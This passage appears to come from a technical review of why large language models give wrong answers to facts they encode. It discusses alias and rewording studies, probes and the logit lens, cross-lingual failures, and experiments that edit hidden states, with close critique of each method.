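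Rare facts are also harder to recall. Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It directly recalls 85% of the encoded facts in the first group but only 63% in the second.

### Other names in the question

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) changes only the name of each question's subject. Its dataset, RedirectQA, combines 14,672 facts from the database Wikidata with 15,888 alternative names taken from Wikipedia's redirects, such as the one from "NYT" to "The New York Times". Pythia-12B, an open base model, correctly answers "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but it answers "actor" when the question uses his pseudonym, Jack Back.

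The study varies the names in the question but keeps the right answer and its accepted forms the same. It therefore tests how a name in the question affects recall, and it provides no evidence on whether an answer loses because its probability is split among its own names.

In all 13 models, some answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Spelling differences had the least effect, and alternative names and abbreviations had the most. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones from the same family. A second wording of the questions gave a similar pattern.

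A preliminary test gave Pythia-12B 14,489 pairs of PopQA questions, with one question in each pair using the subject's Wikipedia title and the other using a different name. In 23.7% of pairs, the model answered only one question correctly, usually the one with the title. When it was right with the title, it was wrong with the other name in 40% of pairs. When it was wrong with the title, it was right with the other name in only 8% of pairs, and some of those right answers may be guesses. For example, the model answers "baseball" when asked which sport José García Castro plays, but correctly answers "soccer", a good guess for almost any athlete, when the question calls him Pepillo II.

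The losses may also occur because the model never learned that two names belong to the same subject. It may have learned what David Guetta does but not that he is also Jack Back. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether pairs of names belonged to the same subject, it scored 52%, where chance was 50%. The model may just be poor at yes-or-no questions, but the result makes it hard to attribute every loss to failed recall.

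Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, compared pairs of wordings in 104 tests and found no significant effect of phrasing. Their rewordings mostly kept the names the same. They also compared overall pass rates, so facts gained and lost could cancel out, whereas RedirectQA counts the changes pair by pair.

### Reasoning before the answer

In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that the models encode but cannot give correctly without reasoning. For facts they do not encode, the figure is only 5% to 20%. Calderon and colleagues take this difference as evidence that reasoning mainly helps a model recall what it has stored. Deduction is a weaker explanation because each question asks for a single fact, but they acknowledge that a model that does not encode a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it, which could also explain the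 difference.

Reasoning helps most where recall without it is weakest. It raises Gemini-3-Pro's recall by about 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it adds 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduces the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

Reasoning could also help merely by making the replies more varied, which would increase the chance that one of eight is right. Calderon and colleagues tested this by counting the questions a model gets right at least once and those it gets right nearly every time. Both counts rose in the models trained to reason, and more variety alone could not make right answers more consistent. In the three larger Gemma3 models, which were only prompted to reason, the first count rose but the second fell, so part of their recovery may be luck.

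The recovery figures include only facts gained through reasoning. After reasoning, a model also gets some facts wrong that it gets right when answering directly, so the net improvement is smaller than these figures.

How reasoning helps is less clear. The model's reasoning becomes part of its prompt and may contain cues that the question lacked, such as details of a band's early years. Calderon and colleagues cite concurrent work by Gekhman and colleagues that attributes the improvement to this kind of priming and to the additional computation. Reasoning does not correct every early commitment. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that Qwen3-8B still recommended walking to a nearby car wash in 85% to 100% of sampled replies after reasoning. However, that task requires noticing that the car has to be there rather than recalling a fact.

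### Cues, recognition and luck

A correct answer to a second prompt may come from the prompt itself, from answer options that the model only had to recognise, or from chance. The studies control for these possibilities to different degrees.

| Study | Cues in the prompt | Recognition | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues; *HACK* | The right replies come first, under a plain prompt | Free answers only | Six right replies out of six |
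| Calderon and colleagues | The passage stops before the answer, and the researchers screened out guessable endings | Separate multiple-choice questions with shuffled options | A majority of eight replies, with checks at other thresholds |
| Nishida and colleagues | Only the name changes, and a second question wording checks the result | Free answers only | One reply per question |

The order of the tests matters. Simhi and colleagues first establish that the model reliably gives the right answer, then look for prompts where it fails, so cues in the second prompt cannot explain why the model seemed to know the fact. Calderon and colleagues infer knowledge from success on a prompt with much more text, which can contain more cues. For example, a passage that gives a band's city, year and other members may let a model trained on a lot of text work out who the bassist is.

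Given the same passages, Gemma3-1B encodes only 14% of the facts, so most of the passages do not contain enough for a weak model to infer the answer. A stronger model could still infer more from the same text. Testing a model on passages about events after its training would show how often it can complete a fact it could not have learned in training.

Recognition is also easier than recall, especially if some of the options are poor. When they can choose from four options, all 13 models do about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, or better. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned the link in both directions. But in the Love and Money example, the reverse question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the options is Friends Again. A model can rule that option out without knowing the fact,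 which raises its chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three.

### What a new wording can separate

Rewording a question separates recall failures from ignorance better than it separates the six explanations from one another. These tests do largely exclude unlucky sampling, because Simhi and colleagues use greedy decoding for the replies they count as errors, and Calderon and colleagues require a majority of eight. Greedy decoding could still miss a more probable whole answer, and replies alone cannot show whether it did.

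None of these studies varies the form of the answer, so they provide little direct evidence on alias splitting or shared first tokens. A simple test would be to ask only for a surname. If a model writes "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith" because both names begin with "Adam", this should help, since the two answers would then start with different tokens.

About a fifth of Mistral-7B's errors in the child version give the wrong first token a probability above 0.5, which, as shown earlier, cannot be explained by splitting the right answer among its aliases. In the instruction-tuned version, a similar share reach 0.9. Unless the right and wrong answers begin with the same token, such an error leaves the right answer too little probability to count as a commitment failure. A study of probabilities in the failing run would therefore class the fact as one the model probably never learned, even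 though the same model gave the right answer six times out of six under another prompt.

The instruction-tuned model's higher probabilities fit the idea that tuning sharpens them, but each model's errors come from a different set of known questions, so the comparison is not clean. Some right answers may also have been scored as wrong, because a new prompt can lead the model to a different right answer, as with "species richness".

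The remaining explanation is that the right token had weak support, but the replies alone don't show why. Rewording the question changes the model's hidden states as well as its output, so the failing run may never have retrieved the answer, or may have retrieved it but given it too little weight at the readout. Telling these apart requires looking inside the failing run, either by decoding its hidden states or by replacing them with states from a wording that works.

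## Studies that read the answer from hidden states

Researchers have two main ways to look for an answer inside the model. One is to train a probe on labelled examples. The other is the logit lens, which needs no training. It takes the hidden state from an earlier layer and applies the model's own readout to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

z_i(v) = w(v) · norm(h_i)

Here h_i is the hidden state at layer i, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its readout. Researchers can use the logit lens to follow the rank of a token such as "Ottawa" from layer to layer.

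Probes and the logit lens support different conclusions. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) explains that a successful probe shows the answer can be decoded from the hidden state. A successful logit lens result is more meaningful because it shows that the answer lies along a direction the model's readout also uses. A failed logit lens result means less, because later layers may still transform the information into a form the readout can use. In *Paths Not Taken* (2025), Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues rely on the logit lens but doubt its reliability in early layers.

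### What can look like knowledge

Readings from both instruments can reflect the type of answer rather than the specific answer. Partway through a question about a capital, the hidden state may favour city names in general. If "Ottawa" climbs from rank 20,000 to rank 50, most of that climb may be common to all cities. Ruscio and Thompson therefore compared right answers with wrong answers of the same type.

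Frequency causes a similar problem. The logit lens includes the baseline that favours common tokens, so a common right answer can rank highly before the model has retrieved anything. A probe can also learn facts from its own training data, such as that Columbia is often the right answer to questions about record labels. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarises further objections, including that results depend on the probe's capacity and that superficial cues can produce high scores.

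The text of the answer may be one such cue. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with a baseline that used only ten features of the visible answer, and the baseline did at least as well. It then used a task built without such cues, in which an ant moves around a grid and a candidate answer gives its final position. The wrong candidates were correct answers for other paths, so a control that used only the candidate scored 0.50, which is chance. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin in the model's output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to track, they scored 0.58 and 0.54. A probe can therefore find information that the output lacks, but the difference here was modest.

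### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Many probes judge one answer at a time. Such a probe may succeed by detecting the model's uncertainty about "Toronto", even if the model doesn't represent "Ottawa" as the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues reduce this problem with a knowledge score that compares right and wrong answers to the same question.

The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1. The researchers added the reference answer when it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions, and used a language model to judge which candidates were right.

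The three external scores were the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability of the token "True" when the model is shown a candidate answer. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. The probe was trained on other questions, mostly ones the model answered correctly, with one right and one wrong answer to each.

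The table shows Gemma's scores for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
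| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Alias splitting cannot explain this error, because the two right names have a total probability of only about 0.012.

The probe did better than every external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap between the probe and the best external score averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and Llama's gap would have been considerably larger without it. A model's output when it checks an answer therefore reveals some of the knowledge that it fails to express when it writes one.

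For 56% of questions, the model gave no right answer in 1,000 samples. In some of these cases, making up 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. The share was 7.2% when the researchers also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%. Few of these cases are likely to be commitment failures, except where the right answer shares a common first token with other answers.

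The 9% should be compared with a baseline, because the reference answer comes from a database while the other candidates come from the model. If the probe often gave the top rank to a wrong name from the same database, such as the author of another book, the 9% would be weaker evidence that the model knows the particular fact.

The probe also reads a hidden state that did not exist when the model wrote its wrong answer, because "Volvo Buses" was in the input when the probe scored it. As with a reworded question, the probe's success does not show that the right answer was represented in the run that produced "BMW".

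Gekhman and colleagues then used the scores to choose among the samples. The table gives average accuracy across the three models.

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Most probable whole answer | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

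Choosing the most probable whole answer tests how often greedy decoding misses a better one. It gained 1.1 points, a net error reduction of about 1.4%. The probe reduced errors by about 3%. Adding the reference answer raised the reduction to 14%, but this can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answer. The 44.3% is not a good measure of knowledge, since 1,000 samples can include lucky guesses.

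### Where signs of correctness appear

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on hidden states at different positions to predict whether a reply was correct. The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the tokens of the answer itself. Probing those tokens improved error detection on almost all of their datasets.

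The signal after the question appears before the model has written any answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that it reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. For example, the signal could indicate that the subject is obscure, but not contain the answer.

Part of the later signal comes from the answer's own text. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) tested 12 models on four question sets. It blocked the flow of information from the question's key words and measured how the probe's predictions changed. For one group of answers, the generated answer held enough information to support the prediction. A probe can therefore detect that an answer looks wrong without any sign of the right one.

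Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to select the best of 30 sampled answers. Gekhman and colleagues describe the result as initial evidence that selecting answers this way can improve accuracy, but their own test, with 1,000 samples, suggests that the improvement is small on difficult questions.

### Do late layers override the right answer?

If the logit lens ranks the right answer first at an earlier layer but the model gives a wrong one, later layers may have overridden the right answer. *Overthinking the Truth* found that the final layers reduced accuracy when the prompt contained false worked examples. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found that stopping at an earlier layer often improved accuracy when the prompt contained harmful context. Unlike ordinary trivia questions, the prompts in both studies pushed the model toward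 an error.

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that a hallucination becomes inevitable after a "commitment layer". (This is a depth in the network, unlike the commitment step, which is a position in the reply.) In one example, OLMo 2 treats a bass at a concert as a fish. The main statistical evidence is a correlation of −0.863 between hallucination rates and a score for the strength of the right associations relative to all active ones. But the paper calculates this score at the final layer, where a low value may only reflect that the wrong answer already dominates.

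In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied the simpler task of counting a letter in a word, such as the i's in "distribution". The task involves no factual recall, but it is a useful parallel because the answer is always 1, 2 or 3, so aliases and shared first tokens matter very little. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters scored close to the 33% expected by chance. Yet in most layers, linear probes at the word's last token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy, even for words outside the probes' training data.

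Datta and colleagues used the logit lens and found that the wrong answer's lead over the right one grew in the last layers. The final layer raised the probability of the model's usual wrong answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7% in Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that late layers suppress a count the model has already computed.

The probe results only partly support this. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy fell below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, so some of the information may never have reached that position. The researchers also trained a separate probe for each letter, so a probe for "i" could learn which common word fragments contain an i and do some of the counting itself.

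The logit-lens result has a different weakness. It comes from about 100 prompts that the model answered wrongly, so the wrong answer was bound to lead at the final layer. The gap between the two answers can grow even while the right answer gains probability. For example, if "1" rises from 0.05 to 0.60 while the right answer, "2", rises from 0.04 to 0.30, the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.30. The result would show an override only if the right token led at one layer and fell behind at a later one.

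DoLa favours tokens that gain probability in late layers, so it would tend to make errors worse if those layers usually suppressed right answers. Its results are mixed, which suggests that late layers help in some cases and hurt in others.

### Competing and missing attractors

*Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) offers a more general explanation of confident errors. It compares a learned fact to an attractor, a region that hidden states move towards from many starting points. Those starting points form the attractor's basin. Information in the prompt can pull the hidden state away from the right basin, or there may be no basin because the model never learned the fact. In both cases, the readout can still give one token a high probability. Only the first case would explain why a model gives a wrong answer about a fact it has learned.

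They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to link 1,600 invented identifiers to five-digit codes. For each identifier i, they averaged the hidden states from several prompts to find a centre, m_i. They then measured the distance from a new hidden state h to the nearest centre:

δ = min over i of ‖h − m_i‖

The distance was below 32 for identifiers the model had learned and above 104 for new ones, for which it invented codes. A cut-off between these values caught every invented code without rejecting a right answer. An entropy cut-off that caught them all would also reject 99.5% of the right answers.

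The method worked less well when the prompt contained a code that conflicted with the learned one. The model gave the learned digit about 77% of the time at the first position, but this fell to near chance by the fifth position, while entropy did not rise. The distance in these cases was 102, close to the values for new identifiers. The nearest centre belonged to the right identifier 96% of the time, but the prompt includes the identifier, so this does not show that the hidden state still contained the right code.

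Liang and colleagues also asked the original model 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents. It answered 149 correctly, and distance separated the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. However, the researchers had calculated the centres from the hidden states for those same 149 questions, which pulled a centre towards each right answer but not towards the wrong ones. This could produce a clear separation even if the hidden states contained no information about correctness.

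Centres from one subject also transferred poorly to others. The researchers measured separation by the probability that a random wrong answer was farther from a centre than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. Centres from questions about capitals scored 0.171 on languages and 0.476 on TruthfulQA. A small network trained on capitals to predict the distance scored 0.887 on languages and continents together, but only 0.620 on continents alone.

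The paper also gives a formula for the share of errors that are confident. If the gap between the two highest logits follows an exponential distribution with mean Δ̄, the share of errors with a gap above Δ* is

C = exp(−Δ*/Δ̄)

A logit gap of about 5 gives an entropy below 0.1, the paper's threshold for a confident error. The mean gap among wrong answers is 0.86 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 3.01 in Qwen2.5-14B, so the formula predicts that 0.3% and 19% of their wrong answers are confident. The measured shares on TriviaQA were 0.3% and 21%. This agreement is good evidence that wider logit gaps make errors more confident in larger models, but it provides little support for attractors because the formula does not depend on them.

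### Right in English, wrong in another language

Questions in other languages let researchers observe an answer's concept separately from the written form the model must produce. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking LLaMA2-7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The logit lens shows "Ottawa" in English in the middle layers, but the model answers with the Chinese name for Toronto. Their dataset has 2,619 facts in 17 languages, and they tested LLaMA2 on 12 of those languages and BLOOM-560M on 7. In wrong replies, the right answer usually rose in the middle layers before a wrong name in the question's language overtook it.

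Lu and colleagues used facts in six languages to estimate how often Llama-3.2-3B represents the right answer but outputs a wrong one. The model answered 21.3% correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer appeared in the middle layers. In the other 78.3%, the model did not retrieve the answer in English either, so failure to convert the English answer into the target language explains only a minority of the errors.

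To improve the conversion, they also took the average hidden state for translation requests, subtracted the average for factual questions, and added the difference at layer 21 when the model answered factual questions. Among cases with the right English answer in the middle layers, the share that ended in a right answer in the target language rose from 40% to 68%. The model can therefore often produce the right written form, but fails to do so when asked for the fact.

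*Lost in Multilinguality* tried a different repair, a linear map that skips the last layers. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM, a net reduction of about 15% to 16% in each model's errors. Translating the top token from the same earlier layer gave only 13.9% accuracy for LLaMA2, partly because one token may be only a fragment of a name. The result also shows that a high average rank does not mean the answer can be read off directly.

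*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when models translated single words. Failure to convert a correct intermediate word into a correct final answer caused more than half of the errors for 65% of language pairs in Aya-23-8B and 78% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These estimates are generous because an intermediate word counted as correct if it appeared at any layer before the last and in any language except the source. Only 31% of the correct intermediate words in Aya and 49% in Llama were in English, so a search for English answers alone would miss many of them.

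These studies show that support for a concept can differ between its names. "Ottawa" and its Chinese name refer to the same city but have separate token vectors and therefore separate scores. The right concept can rank above a rival in English but below it in Chinese. This is not necessarily alias splitting, which depends on a concept's total probability across its names, because ranks cannot be added to find that total. The studies do not establish whether two names in the same language, such as "Saint" and "St", can differ in a similar way.

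In an example from *Lost in Multilinguality*, BLOOM is asked in Chinese which continent contains the Vinson Massif and answers "South America" instead of "Antarctica". The Chinese names of the two continents begin with the same token.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) offers an explanation other than failed conversion for errors in other languages. It attributes much of the cross-lingual gap to replies varying more in the target language, and reduces the gap by combining several replies. The two explanations may be compatible, because a weak link between a concept and its written form could itself make replies more variable. *PolyFact* (2026) found the same pattern of right English answers and poorly ranked target-language forms, and reduced it with training that rewards consistency across languages.

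### Readable information may have no effect

A hidden state can contain information the model does not use. *Internal Planning in Language Models* cites studies in which probes found features that had no role in the model's task. The letter counts may be an example, since a probe can recover them while the model performs near chance. Later layers may not move the information to the position where the model writes its answer, or may not respond to the direction the probe found.

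The logit lens also leaves the question open. It uses the model's own readout, but the model applies that readout only after the last layer. "Ottawa" read from a middle layer could be a step towards the Chinese answer or a by-product with no effect on it. To find out which, researchers have to change that part of the hidden state and measure whether the probability of the Chinese name changes.

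## Experiments that edit the model's internal computation

In the revised version of their paper, Ruscio and Thompson report experiments that edit hidden states. They tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each, and five Qwen3 base models, with 0.6 to 14 billion each.

Each model answered 500 PopQA questions. A question counts as a failure if the first token of the answer's first listed alias does not have the highest logit among tokens that contain a letter or digit. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 358 questions, and the other seven main models failed on 369 to 426. This definition does not require a minimum concept mass, as the one for commitment failures does, so many of these failures probably involve facts that the model never learned.

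### Right answers in the middle layers

The researchers first counted the failures in which the right token was readable, meaning that it outscored up to eight decoys in the middle layers. They scored the tokens with the logit lens, with a method that estimated the final state from each middle-layer state before applying the readout, and with a probe trained to distinguish the right token from the decoys. As a control, they trained an identical probe on labels that marked a random candidate as right.

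| Reader | Readable failures, eight main models | Readable failures, five Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% | 26.8–33.4% |
| Translated states | 33.3–42.5% | 33.6–40.7% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% | 25.1–27.7% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% | 11.5–13.5% |

Picking one of nine candidates at random would succeed 11% of the time, so the control is close to chance. In the main models, the properly trained probe beats the control by 14 to 21 percentage points. That difference is a rough estimate of the share of failures in which the middle layers contain usable information about the right answer. All three readers agreed on only 9.8% to 16.0% of failures.

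The random-label control does not rule out that the probe learned which answers are common, such as Columbia for questions about record labels, because only real labels can teach it that. A stricter control would give the probe the hidden state from a different question of the same type. If the probe still ranked the original question's right answer first, its success would not depend on that question's subject.

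Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the readable information affects the output. In 60 readable failures per model, they removed the right token's direction from the hidden state at the layer where the logit lens read it most strongly. In the main models, this lowered the right token's final margin over its rival by 1.4 to 3.5 logits. Removing an equally large component in a random direction changed the margin by less than 0.1 logits.

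The information therefore affects the model's output. But a transformer layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so part of the removed information would have reached the readout even if no later layer had used it. Removing that part accounts for some of the drop.

### Raising the right token's support

The main edits change the final hidden state, just before the readout. As an invented example, suppose the average state gives the right token a logit of 9 and the rival 11, and the question adds 3 to the right token's logit and 4 to the rival's. The logits are then 12 and 15, so the selection margin, which is the right token's logit minus the rival's, is −3. Of this, −2 comes from the average state (the baseline) and −1 from the question.

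The right token's logit is also the product of two other quantities:

z(g) = π(g) · ‖w(g)‖, where π(g) = h · w(g)/‖w(g)‖

Here ‖w(g)‖ is the length of the token's vector, which is fixed. The support π(g) measures how far the hidden state extends in that vector's direction. The edit sets the support to a target T, the median support of right tokens in the same model's successful answers:

h′ = h + (T − π(g)) · w(g)/‖w(g)‖

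If the right token's vector has length 2 and its logit is 12, its support is 6. Raising the support to T = 8 raises the logit to 16. The edit also changes the rival's logit, because the two token vectors usually overlap. If each added unit of support raises the rival's logit by 0.4, the rival goes from 15 to 15.8 and the right token wins. If each unit raises it by 0.6 instead, the rival reaches 16.2 and stays ahead.

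The table shows how often each edit put the right token first. The second edit sets the rival's support to the median that rivals have in successful answers. (In the Qwen3 models, it can only lower the rival, never raise it.)

| Edit to the final hidden state | Eight main models | Five Qwen3 models |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the right token's support | 83.0–92.2% | 47.0–85.4% |
| Lower the rival's support | 2.6–7.6% | 1.2–5.9% |
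| Both | 85.6–96.7% | 67.3–91.5% |
| Random push of the same length as the first edit | 0.0–0.6% | 0.0–0.8% |

Lowering the rival token's level rarely helps, perhaps because a third token often ranks above the right one too. The edit may also lower the rival too little to make much difference. Removing the rival from the list of candidate tokens would distinguish between these explanations, since the right token would then win only if it had ranked second.

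In the main models, the original rival stays ahead after the first edit in 7.3% to 16.4% of failures. In Qwen3, this share falls from 50.7% in the smallest model to 14.3% in the largest, though not with every increase in size. A formula identifies in advance the cases where the rival stays ahead, but this doesn't independently confirm the explanation, because the formula only calculates the edit's effect on the two logits.

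### What a successful edit can show

The edit requires knowing the right answer, so it cannot be used to correct a model in use. As noted earlier, such an edit can also succeed when the model does not represent the right answer. This one sets the right token's logit to T‖w(g)‖ regardless of its previous value, so it succeeds unless another token has a higher logit.

Comparing the edit with a random push of the same length does not address this problem. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given token vector, so a random push typically changes that token's logit by about 1/64 as much as an equally long push along the vector. The random push was therefore almost bound to fail, whether or not the model represented the right answer.

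A more informative control would promote a wrong answer of the same type. If the model answers "Toronto" when asked for the capital of Canada, the experiment could raise "Montreal" instead of "Ottawa" to the same target. The algebra suggests that the model would often then answer "Montreal". If promoting a wrong answer worked in 85% of failures, a similar success rate for the right answer would show only that the edit was strong.

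The success rate also depends heavily on the target. With the target set to the 25th percentile of successful answers instead of the median, the edit recovers 31.9% to 81.7% of failures in the main models, and with the 75th it recovers 94.4% to 98.4%. A quarter of successful answers had no more support than the 25th percentile, yet many failures remain wrong when edited to that level. Low support for the right token is therefore probably not the whole difference, and the competing tokens may also be stronger in the failures.

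Ruscio and Thompson paired readable and unreadable failures with similar initial margins. Under the logit lens, the readable failures recovered less often in all eight main models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points, although the difference was clear in only five. This is evidence against the readable failures being near misses, which should be easier to repair.

Part of the reason may be that failures with the same margin can have rivals with different logits. Suppose the right token has a logit of 12 and its rival 15 in one failure, while the right token has 8 and its rival 11 in another. Both margins are −3, but an edit that raises the right token's logit to 14 puts it above the rival only in the second failure. In the Qwen3 models, the right token had more support in the readable failures, but the rivals' support did not differ clearly, so this explanation is only partly confirmed.

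The replies counted as failures also include some right answers, because the target is the first token of one particular alias and a correct reply can begin with another. In the main models, the paper's counts imply that 3% to 7% of the failures began with a different accepted alias, and that 2% to 5% were already fully correct. In those cases, the edit only replaces one right name with another.

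### Removing the preference for common tokens

In the main models, the average final state gives the rival a higher logit than the right token in 66.9% to 82.1% of failures. Across all failures, the rival's lead averages 1.1 to 2.0 logits. Baseline logits rise with a token's frequency in ordinary text, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.57, so the right answer may lose because its name is rare.

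Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction in the final state that best matches token frequency. The edit moved the model's choices towards rarer tokens, but it recovered the right token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures. Random removals of the same size recovered 0.5% to 2.1%. In the Qwen3 models, the edit recovered 0.7% to 1.1%, no more than the random control.

The two results are compatible. In the earlier example, removing the entire baseline difference of −2 would still leave the right token 1 behind the rival, because the question itself favours the rival. The negative baselines also partly result from how the rival is chosen. It is by definition the highest-scoring competitor among many thousands of tokens, and tokens with a high baseline are more likely to score highest. Measuring the baseline difference between the right token and the runner-up in correct answers would show how much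 of the pattern is specific to errors.

The frequency direction may also carry other information, so the experiment does not rule out that token frequency affects the computation leading to the final state. However, it does make it unlikely that a general preference for common tokens at the readout explains most of these failures.

### From the first token to the whole answer

The researchers repeated the edits while the model wrote its reply, changing only the first step. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the right token's support produced the right first token in 303 of the 358 failures, but the full answer was right in only 136, up from at least 16 before the edit. Across the main models, the share of full answers that were right rose from 2–5% to 30.5–38.0%.

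Even when the model began with the right token, it usually went on to give a wrong answer. It completed the right answer in at most 35% to 45% of these cases, calculated by dividing the number of right answers by the number of recovered first tokens. The true rate may be lower because some of the right answers began with another alias.

This edit comes after the last layer, so it can affect the rest of the reply only through the token it selects. Typing the same token at the start of the answer would have the same effect. *First-Token Cueing as a Behavioral Probe of Recall Failures in LLMs* (2026) supplies the right first token for factual questions in this way, counts the errors this resolves, and compares them with those that reasoning resolves.

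The first token of an answer is a hint, so completing the answer does not prove that the model had stored the fact. If a question asks for a country and the answer begins with "Port", a model can finish "Portugal" without knowing anything about the subject of the question. If the whole name is a single token, the hint gives away the entire answer. One could estimate how much the hint contributes by giving the same first token with a question about an invented person or book.

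### Borrowing from a wording that works

Another experiment uses hidden states from a successful run instead of constructing an edit from the right token's vector. Ruscio and Thompson wrote each question in four layouts, such as one with "Question" and "Answer" labels and one ending in "The answer is". When a model answered a question correctly in one layout but not in another, they copied hidden states or layer outputs from the last position of the successful prompt into the failing run, then ran the remaining layers.

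The table shows how often this put the right token first. The last quarter of the layers contains attention blocks, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks, the small networks that process each token's vector separately. "Middle layers" are an equally large group from the middle of the network.

| Copied from the successful run | Main models, same fact | Main models, another fact | Qwen3, same fact | Qwen3, another fact |
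|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state entering the last quarter | 55.6–88.9% | 0–12.0% | 66.7–90.0% | 0–23.3% |
| Feed-forward outputs in the last quarter | 50.0–90.0% | 0–9.7% | 56.7–75.0% | 0–31.7% |
| Attention outputs in the last quarter | 24.4–64.0% | 0–35.5% | 31.7–56.7% | 15.0–23.3% |
| All outputs in the middle layers | 38.9–74.2% | | 51.7–76.7% | |

These results are stronger evidence than the edits at the readout, because the experimenter does not construct the right token's direction by hand. They also help explain why one layout fails, which rewording alone could not do. Both runs use the same readout and token vectors, so a rare name's fixed disadvantage cannot by itself explain the failure. In most pairs, before the last quarter of the layers, the successful run already has something that the failing run needs.

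The experiment does not show that the failing run contained the right answer, because the successful run was about to produce that answer and copying its hidden state may bring the answer along. A state copied from a run on another fact usually brings a different answer, so it would be expected to fail. A more useful test would copy the state from a different question with the same answer, such as one about another book by the same author. If that worked equally well, the copied state would carry the author's name but not necessarily the link to the particular book.

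The copies also don't show where the failing run first went wrong, because a strong contribution at one place can make up for a weakness at another. Replacing the late feed-forward outputs alone can be enough to correct the answer, and so can replacing the middle layers.

A search of 500 questions yielded only 18 to 45 pairs for each main model, or about 4% to 9% of the questions. These pairs are unusual because the model can produce the fact with a minor change of layout, so the recovery rates do not apply to failures in general.

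### Claims withdrawn after a normalization error

Ruscio and Thompson corrected a serious error in the first version of their paper. Their code normalized (rescaled) the final hidden state for the readout, but the software they used had already done so. Normalization also multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, so applying it twice changes the vector's direction and can change how the tokens rank. The faulty calculation gave the same top token as the model on only 16% to 88% of test questions, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction.

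The revised paper withdraws the conclusion that models fall into two groups, one limited by weak support for the right answer and the other by strong rival answers. In the first version, raising the right token's support almost never changed Qwen2.5-3B's choice. In the revision, raising that support corrects 90.7% of the model's failures. The prompts and the set of failures also changed between versions, so the normalization error may not explain the whole difference.

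The revision also replaces a claim that the useful support comes from the late layers, because copying from the middle layers often works as well. It drops an analysis of token frequency during training. The old answer checker accepted matches in either direction and counted empty replies as right, but the new one does neither.

For some comparisons in the eight main models, including the one between readable and unreadable failures, the code matched records by question text, so repeated questions could be assigned each other's data. The researchers treat these results as provisional. In the Qwen3 runs, which avoid this problem, readable and unreadable failures differ in the same direction.

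### Sound components outvoted by faulty ones

A weak margin can have many causes earlier in the network. For example, some parts of the model may favour the right token while others together favour a wrong one more strongly. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simpler task, closing brackets in computer code. The prompts contained nested function calls around a three-digit number, and the model had to close one to four brackets. Each possible answer was a single token, so aliases and later tokens could not affect the result.

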